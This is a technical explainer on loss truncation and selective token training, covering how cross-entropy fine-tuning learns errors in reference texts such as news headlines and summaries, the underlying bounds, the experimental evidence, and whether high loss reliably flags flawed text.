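# Loss truncation and selective token training on flawed reference texts

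## How cross-entropy training learns the errors in reference texts

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers adapt it to a task by training it on inputs paired with reference texts, which are the outputs it should reproduce, such as a journalist's summary of a news article or a written answer to a question. Standard training raises the probability of every word in the reference text, including the wrong ones. Loss truncation and selective token training are two families of methods that make some examples or words count for less, or for nothing. Most of these methods decide what to leave out based on how low a probability a model assigns to it.

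### Log loss

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The draft textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats.

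A conditional language model takes an input $x$ and assigns a probability $\hat p(y \mid x)$ to any output text $y$. It works token by token, so the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log \hat p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \hat p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term on the right is the log loss of one token, and the left side is the log loss of the sequence. A token's loss is zero when its probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In the toy example, the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.82 for "all" and 2.53 for "that". During training, the context $y_{<t}$ consists of the reference text's earlier tokens rather than the model's guesses, a practice known as teacher forcing. An error early in a reference text is therefore part of the context for every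 token after it.

The average of the log loss over the data is the cross-entropy, and this is what training minimizes. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, the paper that introduced loss truncation, write out what that amounts to:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \hat p) = -\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[\log \hat p] + \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[\log p_{\text{ref}}]$$

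Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the reference texts. The left side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The first term on the right is the average log loss. The second term does not depend on the model, so training cannot change it. Lowering the average log loss therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount, and the model with the lowest possible loss matches the distribution of the reference texts exactly, including their errors.

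Cross-entropy loss is averaged over the reference texts, which makes it asymmetric. The loss is infinite if the model gives probability zero to even one text in the data, as Kang and Hashimoto point out, but giving probability to texts nobody wrote raises the loss only by leaving less probability for the reference texts.

### The gradient on one token

Training adjusts the model's weights by gradient descent: an algorithm computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The part of the calculation that matters here is short. Let $y$ be the reference token, $u_k$ the logits and $p_k$ the probabilities. By the definition of softmax,

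$$L = -\log p_y = -u_y + \log \sum_k e^{u_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j} = p_j - \mathbb{1}[j = y]$$

where the last symbol is 1 for the reference token and 0 for any other. On the reference token's own logit the gradient is $p_y - 1$, a negative number of size $1 - p_y$. A descent step thus raises that logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$, and lowers every other logit in proportion to the probability its token already had.

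If the reference continues "So long and thanks for" with "all", the gradient on that token's logit has size 0.56. If it continues with "that", the size is 0.92. The contrast is much sharper in a model that already predicts most tokens well. A token with probability 0.99 contributes 0.01, while a token with probability 0.01 contributes 0.99, as much as ninety-nine of the easy tokens put together. (The effect on the weights also depends on the rest of the network, but this factor enters every update.)

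Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, tracked these probabilities while fine-tuning existing models on article–summary pairs. In one example, a report from Belfast about a suspect package at an MP's office, the reference summary contains the word "package", which the article supports, and the word "Party", which they class as unsupported. The model predicted "package" with high confidence early in training and learned "Party" only later. On the dataset that includes this example, factual errors, as measured by an automatic checker, also rose gradually with longer training. This is probably because supported tokens contribute almost nothing to the gradient once their probabilities are near one, so the remaining training signal comes from tokens to which the model still assigns low probability, including unsupported ones.

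### Three answers to one input

Suppose that a dataset contains many copies of one input, and that the reference text is A in 60% of them, B in 30% and C in 10%. Let each answer be a single token. The average log loss is then

$$-0.6 \log p_A - 0.3 \log p_B - 0.1 \log p_C$$

and it is lowest, at about 0.90, when the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that gave C a probability of only 0.01, and shared the rest between A and B in the old ratio of two to one, would have an average loss of 1.04. Further training would bring C back up. At the optimum, each example with C raises the logit of C by 0.9 units and each of the others lowers it by 0.1. There are nine others for every C, so the two effects cancel. At any lower probability for C they do not, and C gains.

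A program that samples from the trained model will therefore output C one time in ten. *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture notes by Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2024), gives the general rule that, with enough cases of the same preceding tokens and different next ones, the model learns the distribution of the next token. C may be a slip that one writer in ten made, or a correct answer that only one writer in ten knew. The loss and gradient are the same in both cases, so the trained models are identical.

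Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would output A every time. This removes C when generating text, without a change to training, but it also removes B, and Jurafsky and Martin observe that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Greedy decoding also relies on the model fitting the data. Kang and Hashimoto fitted a single bell curve to points in two clumps, a valid one around zero and an invalid one to the right. The curve with the lowest log loss spans both clumps and peaks between them, where there is hardly any data.

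Most real datasets have only one reference text for each input, and what the model learns from one example carries over to others. Kang and Hashimoto describe a headline about a Microsoft software release. The headline ends in "Thursday", although no day appears in the text under it. A model can give that word a high probability only if it tends to add days to headlines in general, and then many of the days will be wrong.

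### Kinds of flaw, and how common they are

Content that the source doesn't support is a different flaw from content that is false. The "Thursday" in the headline, for example, may well have been right. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls unsupported content a hallucination. A hallucination is intrinsic if it misrepresents information from the article, and extrinsic if it adds information that the article does not contain. Either kind can happen to be true. One reference summary in the study correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article never mentions the year. A summary can also faithfully repeat an article's mistake. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, likewise treats a common human falsehood that a model has learned from its training data as a factuality problem rather than a hallucination.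 Malformed text, such as an answer that breaks off or is in the wrong format, is a third kind of flaw, whether or not its facts are correct.

Whether a true but unsupported detail is a flaw depends on the task, and Maynez and colleagues accept such details when they improve the summary. These details are a problem for training because the model has to predict something the journalist knew, such as a year, from a source that doesn't include it.

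An older but much-cited study measured how often reference summaries contain unsupported words in XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article's "summary" is the journalist's introductory sentence, which often contains details that the rest of the article does not repeat. Three annotators each read 500 article–summary pairs from the test set and marked the unsupported words. In 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, all three marked at least one of the same words as a hallucination. By the same criterion, 73.1% of the summaries contained extrinsic hallucinations and 7.4% contained intrinsic ones. These figures do not measure falsehood, because the researchers presumed the journalists' sentences to be factual and left them out of their truth check.

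The models trained on XSum produced unsupported content at close to the journalists' rate, but without the journalists' knowledge. Of the four models that Maynez and colleagues had annotators assess, the best hallucinated in 73.1% of its summaries. All three annotators judged only 7.8% of its summaries to be unsupported but true. The references don't explain all of the errors. Intrinsic hallucinations appeared in 16.9% of this model's summaries, more than twice the journalists' rate, and Maynez and colleagues attribute these to the models' poor understanding of the document.

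Hospital discharge summaries also contain statements that their source documents do not support. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, split physicians' summaries for 200 admissions into 33,522 facts and used a language model to check each one against the earlier clinical notes. The check found no support for 81.2% of the facts. Many of these are presumably correct, since doctors make decisions at discharge that no earlier note records. *Reverse Probing* (2026) reports a much lower figure for 100 summaries that doctors wrote for patients and two medical experts annotated: unsupported spans made up 7.33% of the tokens, with an average of 2.86 such spans per summary. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the studies used different source documents and one counted facts while the other counted tokens. The token count is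 more useful for deciding whether to drop a whole example or only a few words of it, because it shows that a text can contain several unsupported statements while more than nine-tenths of its tokens are sound.

Factual errors are also common in some fine-tuning data. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) examined 2,676 conversations about studying abroad, all generated by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model. All of them passed automatic format checks, but 11 of 40 randomly sampled answers (27.5%) contained a clear factual error, and 16 (40%) did on a looser count. The sample is small, with a 95% interval of 16% to 43% around the lower figure, and a single AI judge scored it. The evidence that the fine-tuned model learned errors from this data is firmer. Hosen checked outside sources to confirm four errors that the fine-tuned model made and the original model did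 not make on the same prompts, and found errors of the same type in the training answers for all four. One of the four was the false claim that foreign students in Australia become eligible for the public health scheme after some months of residence. Mathematics data also contain errors. *RREDCoT* (2026) reports that manual inspection of one training set found an error rate of 15%, although most of its sources were supposedly curated.

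How much harm a given share of errors does is less settled. The A/B/C example suggests that the harm is proportional, so that training on text with 10% errors would produce output with 10% errors. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a larger effect, a dramatic drop in the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning on data of which only 10% was incorrect. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) found a steadier decline in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to school mathematics problems in which they had planted realistic mistakes. Average accuracy fell from 43.61% with clean data to 13.80% when every solution was corrupt. A later round of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, raised accuracy to about 60% at every level of corruption, the same as after clean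 data. This is encouraging for tasks where a program can check the answer, but news summaries have no answer key, so the choice of what to train on matters more for them.

### Masking

Developers already have a device for keeping text out of the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the tokens of the prompt provide context but receive no gradient, and the loss covers the response alone. This is masking. With a mask $m_t$ that is 1 for tokens to train on and 0 for the others, the loss becomes

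$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t} \sum_t m_t \log \hat p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A masked token has no loss of its own, so its $1 - p$ term disappears. But under teacher forcing, the token stays in the text as context for later tokens. Masking only stops this occurrence from making the token more probable, and doesn't teach the model that the token is wrong.

Masking also works within a reference text, provided that someone can tell which tokens to mask. Labels for flawed content are expensive and mostly do not exist, but training already computes the log loss, and there is some evidence that it is a useful guide. In the mathematics data behind *RREDCoT*, nearly all the trivial-looking questions labeled "hard" and lacking a worked solution had wrong reference answers, and Kang and Hashimoto found higher losses on headlines with unsupported facts. But in the A/B/C example, a well-trained model has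 a log loss of 2.30 on C whether C is an error or rare but correct, so a loss cutoff cannot separate the two cases. Each of these methods should therefore be judged by whether it removes flawed content from the training signal or suppresses all rare content, including what is correct.

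## Loss truncation: dropping the training examples with the highest loss

Loss truncation first trains the model on all the data as usual, then continues training but drops whole examples, starting with those with the highest log loss, up to a chosen share $c$ of the data. The method doesn't require anyone to label flawed texts. Kang and Hashimoto arrived at this rule by evaluating a model on how hard it is to tell its outputs from the reference texts, rather than on cross-entropy.

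### Total variation distance

Imagine a judge who sees an input and one output text. A fair coin has decided whether the text comes from the references or from the model, and the judge has to guess which. An ideal judge knows the text's probability under both distributions and names the one that gives it more. If $e$ is this judge's error rate, the total variation distance (TV) between model and references is

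$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p_{\text{ref}}) = 1 - 2e = \tfrac12 \sum_y |\hat p(y) - p_{\text{ref}}(y)|$$

for a single input, and the average of this over all inputs in general. If the two distributions are identical, the judge can only guess, so $e$ is one half and the distance is 0. If they have no text in common, the judge never errs and the distance is 1. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of lecture notes, takes the sum on the right as the definition and relates it to the best test that anyone could run on one sample.

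In the A/B/C example, where the references are A in 60% of cases, B in 30% and C in 10%, a model that always outputs A is at a distance of 0.4 from the references. The judge attributes every A to the model and everything else to the references, so it is wrong only when a reference is A, which happens in 30% of its judgments. Each of the model's outputs is an ordinary answer, and the judge can detect the model only because it never produces B or C. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) points out that a human judge would miss this, because people can't see which texts a model is unable to write.

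Total variation distance penalizes a missing text much less than cross-entropy does. A model that never outputs C and splits its probability two to one between A and B has an infinite log loss but a total variation distance of only 0.1.

This difference also matters when a model cannot fit all of its data, as in Kang and Hashimoto's example of a single bell curve fitted to two clumps of points. In a version with round numbers, 80% of the points lie around 0 and 20% around 10, each clump with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a bell curve of the same width, and only its center can move. The log loss of a point is then half its squared distance from the center, plus a constant, so the average loss is lowest when the center is at the average of all the points, which is 2. Hardly any points lie there, and the total variation distance is 0.72. With the center at 0 it is 0.20, about as low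 as this curve can get. Truncation also moves the center to 0, because the points around 10 have the highest loss when the center is at 2, and the average of the points left after dropping them is 0. In Kang and Hashimoto's version, with $c = 0.2$, the center that minimizes their truncated bound is nearly the same as the one that minimizes total variation distance.

### A bound that tolerates dropped data

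Minimizing total variation distance directly is difficult. One approach is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a second network to play the judge, but the GAN that Kang and Hashimoto tested was the easiest of all their systems to tell from the references. They therefore looked for something easy to minimize that bounds the distance from above. Ordinary log loss already does this through Pinsker's inequality:

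$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p_{\text{ref}})^2 \le \tfrac12 \,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \hat p)$$

In the earlier example, where the model gave C a probability of 0.01, the KL divergence is 0.14. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most 0.27, and its true value is 0.09. Once the divergence reaches 2, the inequality gives no information, because the distance between any two distributions is at most 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares (2024)* lists sharper alternatives for that range. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends one of them, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, which stays below 1 for any finite divergence. Neither inequality helps if the model gives C a probability of zero, because the divergence is then infinite even though the distance is 0.1.

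Kang and Hashimoto's solution is to leave some of the data out of the divergence. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of the examples that training keeps and $q$ the distribution of those it drops, so that $p_{\text{ref}} = (1-c)\,p_t + c\,q$. Their Proposition 1 states that for any $c$ between 0 and 1, and any such split,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p_{\text{ref}})^2 \le \tfrac12 \,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat p) + 2c + c^2$$

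The proof begins with the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through $p_t$ cannot be shorter than the direct route:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p_t) + \mathrm{TV}(p_t, p_{\text{ref}})$$

By the definition of the split, $p_t - p_{\text{ref}} = c\,(p_t - q)$. The last term is therefore $c$ times the distance between $p_t$ and $q$, and so at most $c$. Squaring both sides gives

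$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p_{\text{ref}})^2 \le \mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p_t)^2 + 2c\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p_t) + c^2$$

Pinsker's inequality bounds the first term on the right by $\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\hat p)$. The distance in the middle term is at most 1, so that term is at most $2c$, which completes the proof.

That last replacement is wasteful. Applying Pinsker's inequality before squaring gives a tighter bound:

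$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p_{\text{ref}}) \le c + \sqrt{\tfrac12 \,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat p)}$$

An even tighter bound is possible because $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a mixture of $p_t$ and $q$. The model's distance to $p_{\text{ref}}$ is at most the average of its distances to $p_t$ and $q$, weighted as in the mixture, and its distance to $q$ is at most 1. This multiplies the square root by $1-c$. The table compares the three bounds for a model that fits the kept data well, with a divergence of 0.08.

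| Drop fraction $c$ | Proposition 1 | $c + \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ | $c + (1-c)\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Even if the model fits the kept data perfectly, Proposition 1 gives no useful bound once $2c + c^2$ reaches 1, at $c = \sqrt2 - 1$, or about 0.41. Kang and Hashimoto's main experiment used $c = 0.6$. The tighter versions give only a weak bound at that value. With a perfect fit, they still allow a distance of 0.6, at which an ideal judge is right 80% of the time.

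A second gap between the theorem and the experiment is that nobody can compute the divergence from the kept data, because it contains the unknown entropy of those texts (a measure of how varied they are). Kang and Hashimoto instead use the log loss, which is never smaller than the divergence. But the log loss of a whole headline averaged 20.5 even for the headlines that their audit found to be supported by the article, and half of that is about ten times the largest possible distance. So the bound gives a reason to try truncation, but it does not certify any particular model trained with it.

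### From the bound to the highest losses

The case for loss truncation can be set out as follows:

1. Outputs that an ideal judge cannot tell from the reference texts are as good as the reference texts.
2. Training should therefore make the total variation distance small.
3. Log loss bounds this distance, but a few texts that the model cannot fit make the bound useless.
4. Leaving out a share $c$ of the data keeps the bound finite, at a cost that depends only on $c$.
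5. The examples to leave out are those with the highest log loss, since this is cheap to do and these examples are often invalid.
6. A model trained on the rest will therefore be harder to tell from the references and less prone to repeat their errors.

The mathematics covers the third and fourth steps. The fifth is a heuristic, as Kang and Hashimoto acknowledge, because searching every possible subset of the data is infeasible. Whether truncation removes *flawed* content depends almost entirely on that fifth step.

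Proposition 1 holds for any dropped fraction, even if training drops examples at random or drops only the correct ones. In the A/B/C example, suppose that $c = 0.1$ and that the model can fit whatever data remain. Dropping every C leaves a model that outputs A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, at a distance of 0.1 from the references. Dropping the same number of A's instead keeps all three answers, at a distance of only 0.04. The divergence from the kept data is zero in both cases, so the bound is the same. However, the log loss is lower without the C's (0.64) than without some of the A's (0.94), and the whole difference comes from the entropy term that the heuristic ignores. Dropping rare answers makes the remaining texts more uniform and therefore easier to predict, whether C is right or wrong.

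Dropping outliers has a long history in statistics, where it can come with stronger guarantees. A 2025 university lecture, *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds*, discusses the truncated mean, which estimates an average when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is corrupt. Its error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the clean data have a bounded second moment, meaning roughly that they don't spread out too far. That condition lets a statistician treat extreme points as suspect. Proposition 1 has no comparable condition, such as an assumption that correct texts are easy to predict.

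The goal itself is also a problem, because total variation distance is smallest, at zero, when the model matches the references exactly, flaws included. If a model can match them, minimizing total variation gives the same result as minimizing log loss. In the A/B/C example, both give C a probability of 0.1. The bell curve ignores the second clump only because it cannot cover both, whereas a language model can usually learn to write both kinds of text, including headlines with an added "Thursday". So when truncation removes such a habit, it does so by dropping the highest-loss examples, which moves the model away from the references. Real models never fit their data perfectly, so Kang and Hashimoto could reply that a robust objective wastes less effort on texts the model cannot predict, but that argument is still about which texts are hard for the model rather than which are wrong.

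Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, describe the tradeoff more neutrally, in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under the data, and recall is the share of the data that the model can produce. They prove that training with loss truncation is equivalent to optimizing precision at a fixed recall of $1-c$. Training therefore doesn't penalize the model for failing to produce the dropped share of the data, whatever it contains.

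### The algorithm

Training has two phases. The first is the hot start, a period of ordinary training on all the data, for which Kang and Hashimoto give two reasons. The model predicts everything badly at the beginning, so a high loss is weak evidence that a text is flawed, and an early cutoff would throw out valid examples. The hot start also lets the model learn from the wording of headlines that are well written but contain an invented fact, before truncation removes them.

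In the second phase the algorithm does three things with each small batch of examples:

1. It computes the log loss of every example in the batch.
2. It compares each loss with a cutoff, the value that a share $c$ of recent losses exceeded. A histogram of the last 10,000 examples supplies this value, and the algorithm updates it every 10,000 examples. For a smaller dataset it can use all the data.
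3. It sets the loss of every example above the cutoff to zero and updates the model on the others.

An example with zero loss has no gradient, so the model learns nothing from it at that step. The algorithm recomputes the loss the next time the example comes up, and may keep it then. In practice, dropped examples have some tendency to stay dropped, because the model trains only on the kept ones, which should widen the gap between their losses. The cutoff falls as losses fall, so the dropped share stays at about $c$. With $c = 0.6$, the algorithm discards about 60% of the examples even if every text in the dataset is correct.

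In the A/B/C example, if the hot start runs to convergence, the model assigns the answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with losses of 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30. With $c = 0.1$, training then drops the C's, so nothing raises C's logit and its probability drifts toward zero. With $c = 0.4$, training also drops the B's, and the model ends up answering A every time. The dropped answers disappear because training on other answers to the same input lowers their probability. When each input has only one reference text, this effect has to come from training on similar examples, and text that the model learned during the hot start may persist.

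Kang and Hashimoto's published code drops whole sequences, and which ones it drops depends on whether the token losses are summed or averaged. The theory uses the log loss of the whole text, which is a sum over tokens and so tends to be higher for longer texts. The usage example provided with the code instead averages the loss over the sequence before applying the cutoff. For example, a text with one surprising token with a loss of 8 and nine easy tokens with a loss of 1 each has a total loss of 17 and an average of 1.7. Adding twenty more easy tokens would raise the total to 37 but lower the average to about 1.2. Summing therefore makes long texts more likely to be dropped than short ones, while averaging makes a single wrong word easier to miss in a long text.

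Versions of the same rule are still used to clean data. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle? (2026)*, on detecting difficult sentences in several languages, describes a "small-loss trick" that might, for example, keep the 75% of examples with the lowest losses at each pass through the data. It counts a sentence as noisy only if it falls in the high-loss group on all five passes, which is more cautious than relying on the loss at one point in training.

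### Rejection sampling

A user still has to choose how to generate text from a model trained with truncation. Kang and Hashimoto propose sequence-level rejection sampling for users who want only reliable outputs. For each input, the program samples $N$ complete outputs, ranks them by the model's log loss, keeps the fraction $\alpha$ with the lowest loss, and picks one of those at random. With $N = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it would choose among the ten sampled outputs with the highest probability under the model.

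Selecting outputs by their probability applies the logic of truncation to what the model generates instead of to its training texts. It works with any model that can compute the probability of its outputs, including one trained without truncation. One of Kang and Hashimoto's examples is an article reporting that the investment fund Fidelity had raised its stake in the sportswear maker Puma to just over five percent. The procedure rejected the garbled "Boost higher first-half stake in Puma says Puma" and selected "Fidelity increases stake in Puma". The selected headline is correct but leaves out the figure, which the human headline included. The omission is plausibly a side effect of selecting for probability, since every extra detail adds to the log loss.

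### The headline experiment

Kang and Hashimoto ran their main test on Gigaword, a dataset that pairs the opening of a news article, as input, with its headline, as reference text. They trained an LSTM, a type of neural network common before transformers. The baseline model trained for 200,000 steps with the ordinary loss. The truncated model trained for 100,000 steps of hot start and then 100,000 with $c = 0.6$. That setting must also discard many sound headlines, since their audit had found unsupported facts in only 35% of headlines. The truncated phase began with a learning rate of 0.1, while the baseline's training began at 1, so the two models may have differed in learning rate schedule as well as loss.

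They measured distinguishability with HUSE, a score that Hashimoto and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. Crowd workers rate how typical each model-generated and reference headline is. A simple classifier then labels each headline as model output or reference, based on the 16 headlines most similar to it in average rating and the model's log probability per token. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so 1 means the two groups are indistinguishable and 0 means they are perfectly separable. A second classifier uses only the human ratings, and twice its error rate is the quality score. The diversity score is 1 plus HUSE minus the quality score. It falls when adding the model's probabilities makes classification more accurate than using ratings alone, as happens when the model assigns very low probability to some of the references.

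In a separate survey of 312 examples, two crowd workers per headline rated how much of the headline's information was in the article. In the table, "beam search" refers to a decoding method that keeps several partial outputs at a time and looks for a highly probable complete one, and "plain sampling" refers to drawing each token from the model's full distribution.

| Training and decoding | HUSE | Quality | Diversity | Factuality |
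|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, plain sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| Truncation, plain sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 | not tested |
| Log loss, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 3.51 |
| Truncation, rejection sampling | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 3.79 |
| Log loss, rejection sampling | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human headlines | – | – | – | 3.63 |

With plain sampling, truncation raised quality by 0.12 and lowered diversity by 0.10. The sample outputs are consistent with these changes. For an article about deadly floods in southern Africa, the ordinary model produced headlines about an earthquake and "child farming", while the truncated model's headlines were about the floods.

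The improvement in HUSE from 0.55 to 0.58 is weak evidence. If the classifier worked with 312 generated headlines and as many references, chance would typically move each score by about 0.04. Kang and Hashimoto also used only nine raters per headline, whereas Hashimoto and colleagues had found that summarization needs more than twenty for an accurate estimate. Finally, a better classifier could only lower HUSE, so a score of 0.58 means that the total variation distance is at least 0.42, but not that it is smaller than the ordinary model's.

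The comparison with top-$k$ and top-$p$ sampling, which also cut off improbable text, is clearer. Top-$k$ sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable next tokens, and top-$p$ sampling from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. Kang and Hashimoto chose $k = 100$ and $p = 0.9$ so that the ordinary model's outputs would have about the same entropy as the truncated model's. Both settings had a HUSE of 0.32. Their quality scores, 0.73 and 0.67, were close to truncation's 0.70, but their diversity scores, 0.59 and 0.65, were much lower. So for roughly the same quality, leaving improbable texts out of training reduced diversity less than blocking improbable tokens during generation.

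Kang and Hashimoto also report that truncation and rejection sampling, or a blend of the two, beat every baseline on quality and diversity together. Their baselines did not include lowering the temperature, a common adjustment that makes probable tokens more probable. Hashimoto and colleagues had tried this on a headline model without truncation. At a temperature of 0.7, the model matched the 0.92 quality of truncation with rejection sampling, and its diversity was 0.34, compared with 0.12 for that method. A blend of Kang and Hashimoto's two methods with a diversity of 0.34 would have a quality of about 0.86. The two studies used different models and different numbers of raters, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they make the claimed advantage over ordinary training doubtful at the high-quality end.

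### Truncation without rejection sampling

The factuality score of 3.79 is the most striking result, because it is higher than the score of the human headlines. This can happen because the survey measured whether the article supported a headline, not whether the headline was true, and many of the journalists' headlines contain facts that aren't in the article. Kang and Hashimoto say that their approach biases the model toward easily predicted headlines. The lead over beam search, 0.28 points with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.06, is too large to be chance.

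But the score reflects both truncation and rejection sampling. Kang and Hashimoto don't report factuality for the truncated model with plain sampling or for the ordinary model with rejection sampling, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Rejection sampling could account for much of the gain. Beam search, which also favors probable outputs, raised the ordinary model's factuality from 2.96 to 3.51 with no change to training.

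The further tests in the appendix don't settle the matter. They use only automatic scores that count words shared with the reference text, so a model can score higher by reproducing unsupported details. On ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that output and reference share in the same order, the ordinary model with beam search scored 41.4. The truncated model scored between 33.4 and 40.9 with four settings of top-$k$ and top-$p$ sampling. There is no score for the truncated model with beam search.

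The appendix also describes a smaller experiment on E2E, a task in which the model turns structured data about a restaurant into a short text. Truncation raised the BLEU score, another measure of word overlap, from 0.64 to 0.72 with $c = 0.9$, which discards nine-tenths of the examples after the hot start. Scores fell slightly as training kept more of the data, to 0.69 at $c = 0.5$. The gain seems more likely to come from the model settling on the most common phrasings, which overlap with many references, than from the removal of flawed texts, since it seems unlikely that nine in ten were flawed. Kang and Hashimoto did not measure the accuracy of these texts.

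Later studies have tested truncation on its own. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, fine-tuned BART, a pretrained transformer, on five summarization and simplification datasets and counted the outputs that contained a name, date, number or medical condition absent from the source. Truncation lowered this share on all five:

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss truncation |
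|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3% | 42.7% |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7% | 4.6% |
| ASSET (general sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% |
| XSum (news) | 76.9% | 72.6% |

These results come from single runs, but they show that truncation can reduce unsupported content without rejection sampling. The effect is uneven, with hardly any improvement on XSum, where unsupported details are especially common. A model that writes fewer names and numbers will improve on this measure, even if the ones it leaves out were correct. On Cochrane, ROUGE-L (in a version for longer summaries) fell from 44.7 to 37.6 along with the unsupported details, so the outputs lost correct content with the incorrect or moved away from the references in other ways.

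Verine and colleagues tested truncation on story writing, using a one-billion-parameter OLMo model and a drop fraction of 0.25. Precision rose from 81.4 to 85.5 and recall stayed at 8.9, so truncation did not reduce coverage in this experiment. They also tried a loss that does the opposite, skipping the texts the model finds most probable. It raised precision to the same 85.5 and recall to 9.3. Because skipping the easiest stories helped precision as much as skipping the hardest, the gain here probably did not come from removing bad stories.

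## Does a high loss mark flawed text?

Loss truncation can remove flawed content only to the extent that flawed reference texts have higher losses than sound ones. Headlines with unsupported facts tend to have higher losses, but on several other datasets the difference is small, and it shrinks or disappears once a model has learned the errors.

### Four causes of a high loss

The average log loss is the entropy of the reference texts plus the model's divergence from them, and neither depends on whether a text is correct.

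An XSum article about flood damage in southern Scotland can illustrate four reasons for a high loss. The first is a flaw in the reference summary, which attributes the floods to "Storm Frank" although the article never names the storm. The model therefore has to predict the name without support from the article.

Correct but rare content can also raise the loss. Suppose the summary had mentioned Peeblesshire, a county that the article does name. The mention would be correct, but a model might still give the word a low probability because few texts contain it.

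A high loss can also mean that many continuations are equally good. The summary opens with "Clean-up operations", but "Repair work" would have served as well. If there are twenty equally common ways to begin, a perfect model gives each a probability of 0.05, and the loss is 3.0 whichever one the journalist chose. The same may be true of the worked solutions that developers now use to teach models to reason. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning, the tokens it treats as key to the reasoning had average losses of 1.53 on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and 1.78 on solutions by gpt-oss-120b, both well above the average for all tokens. A solution could plausibly go several ways at these points, and a developer would especially want to keep these tokens in training.

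Finally, the loss may be high because the model hasn't learned the task yet. A model that hasn't been trained on XSum summaries doesn't predict that the text will end after one sentence, so the end of the text has a high loss until the model has had a little training.

### Errors that are easy to predict

Flawed text can also have a low loss. An error that recurs in the reference texts becomes predictable, so a loss cutoff will tend to keep it. Flores and Cohan found an example in Cochrane, a dataset that pairs abstracts of medical reviews with plain-language summaries by experts. Some summaries contain the phrase "The evidence is current to", followed by a date that is not in the abstract. Models learn the phrase and then generate a date that the abstract doesn't support. For one review of a pregnancy treatment, BART with ordinary fine-tuning gave February 2019, and another published system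 gave both May 2017 and March 2017 in the same summary.

Once a model has learned the phrase, the loss on its words is almost zero. The loss on the date is higher, but if the model spreads its probability evenly over twelve months and ten years, that loss is 4.8, which adds only 0.016 to the average loss per token of a 300-token summary.

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, deliberately created predictable errors. They took XSum examples in which both the article and the summary mention England, and replaced England with China in about half of the summaries. They also made three similar swaps. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would give each name a probability of one half, so the right name and the wrong one would both have a loss of 0.69, and no loss cutoff could separate them.

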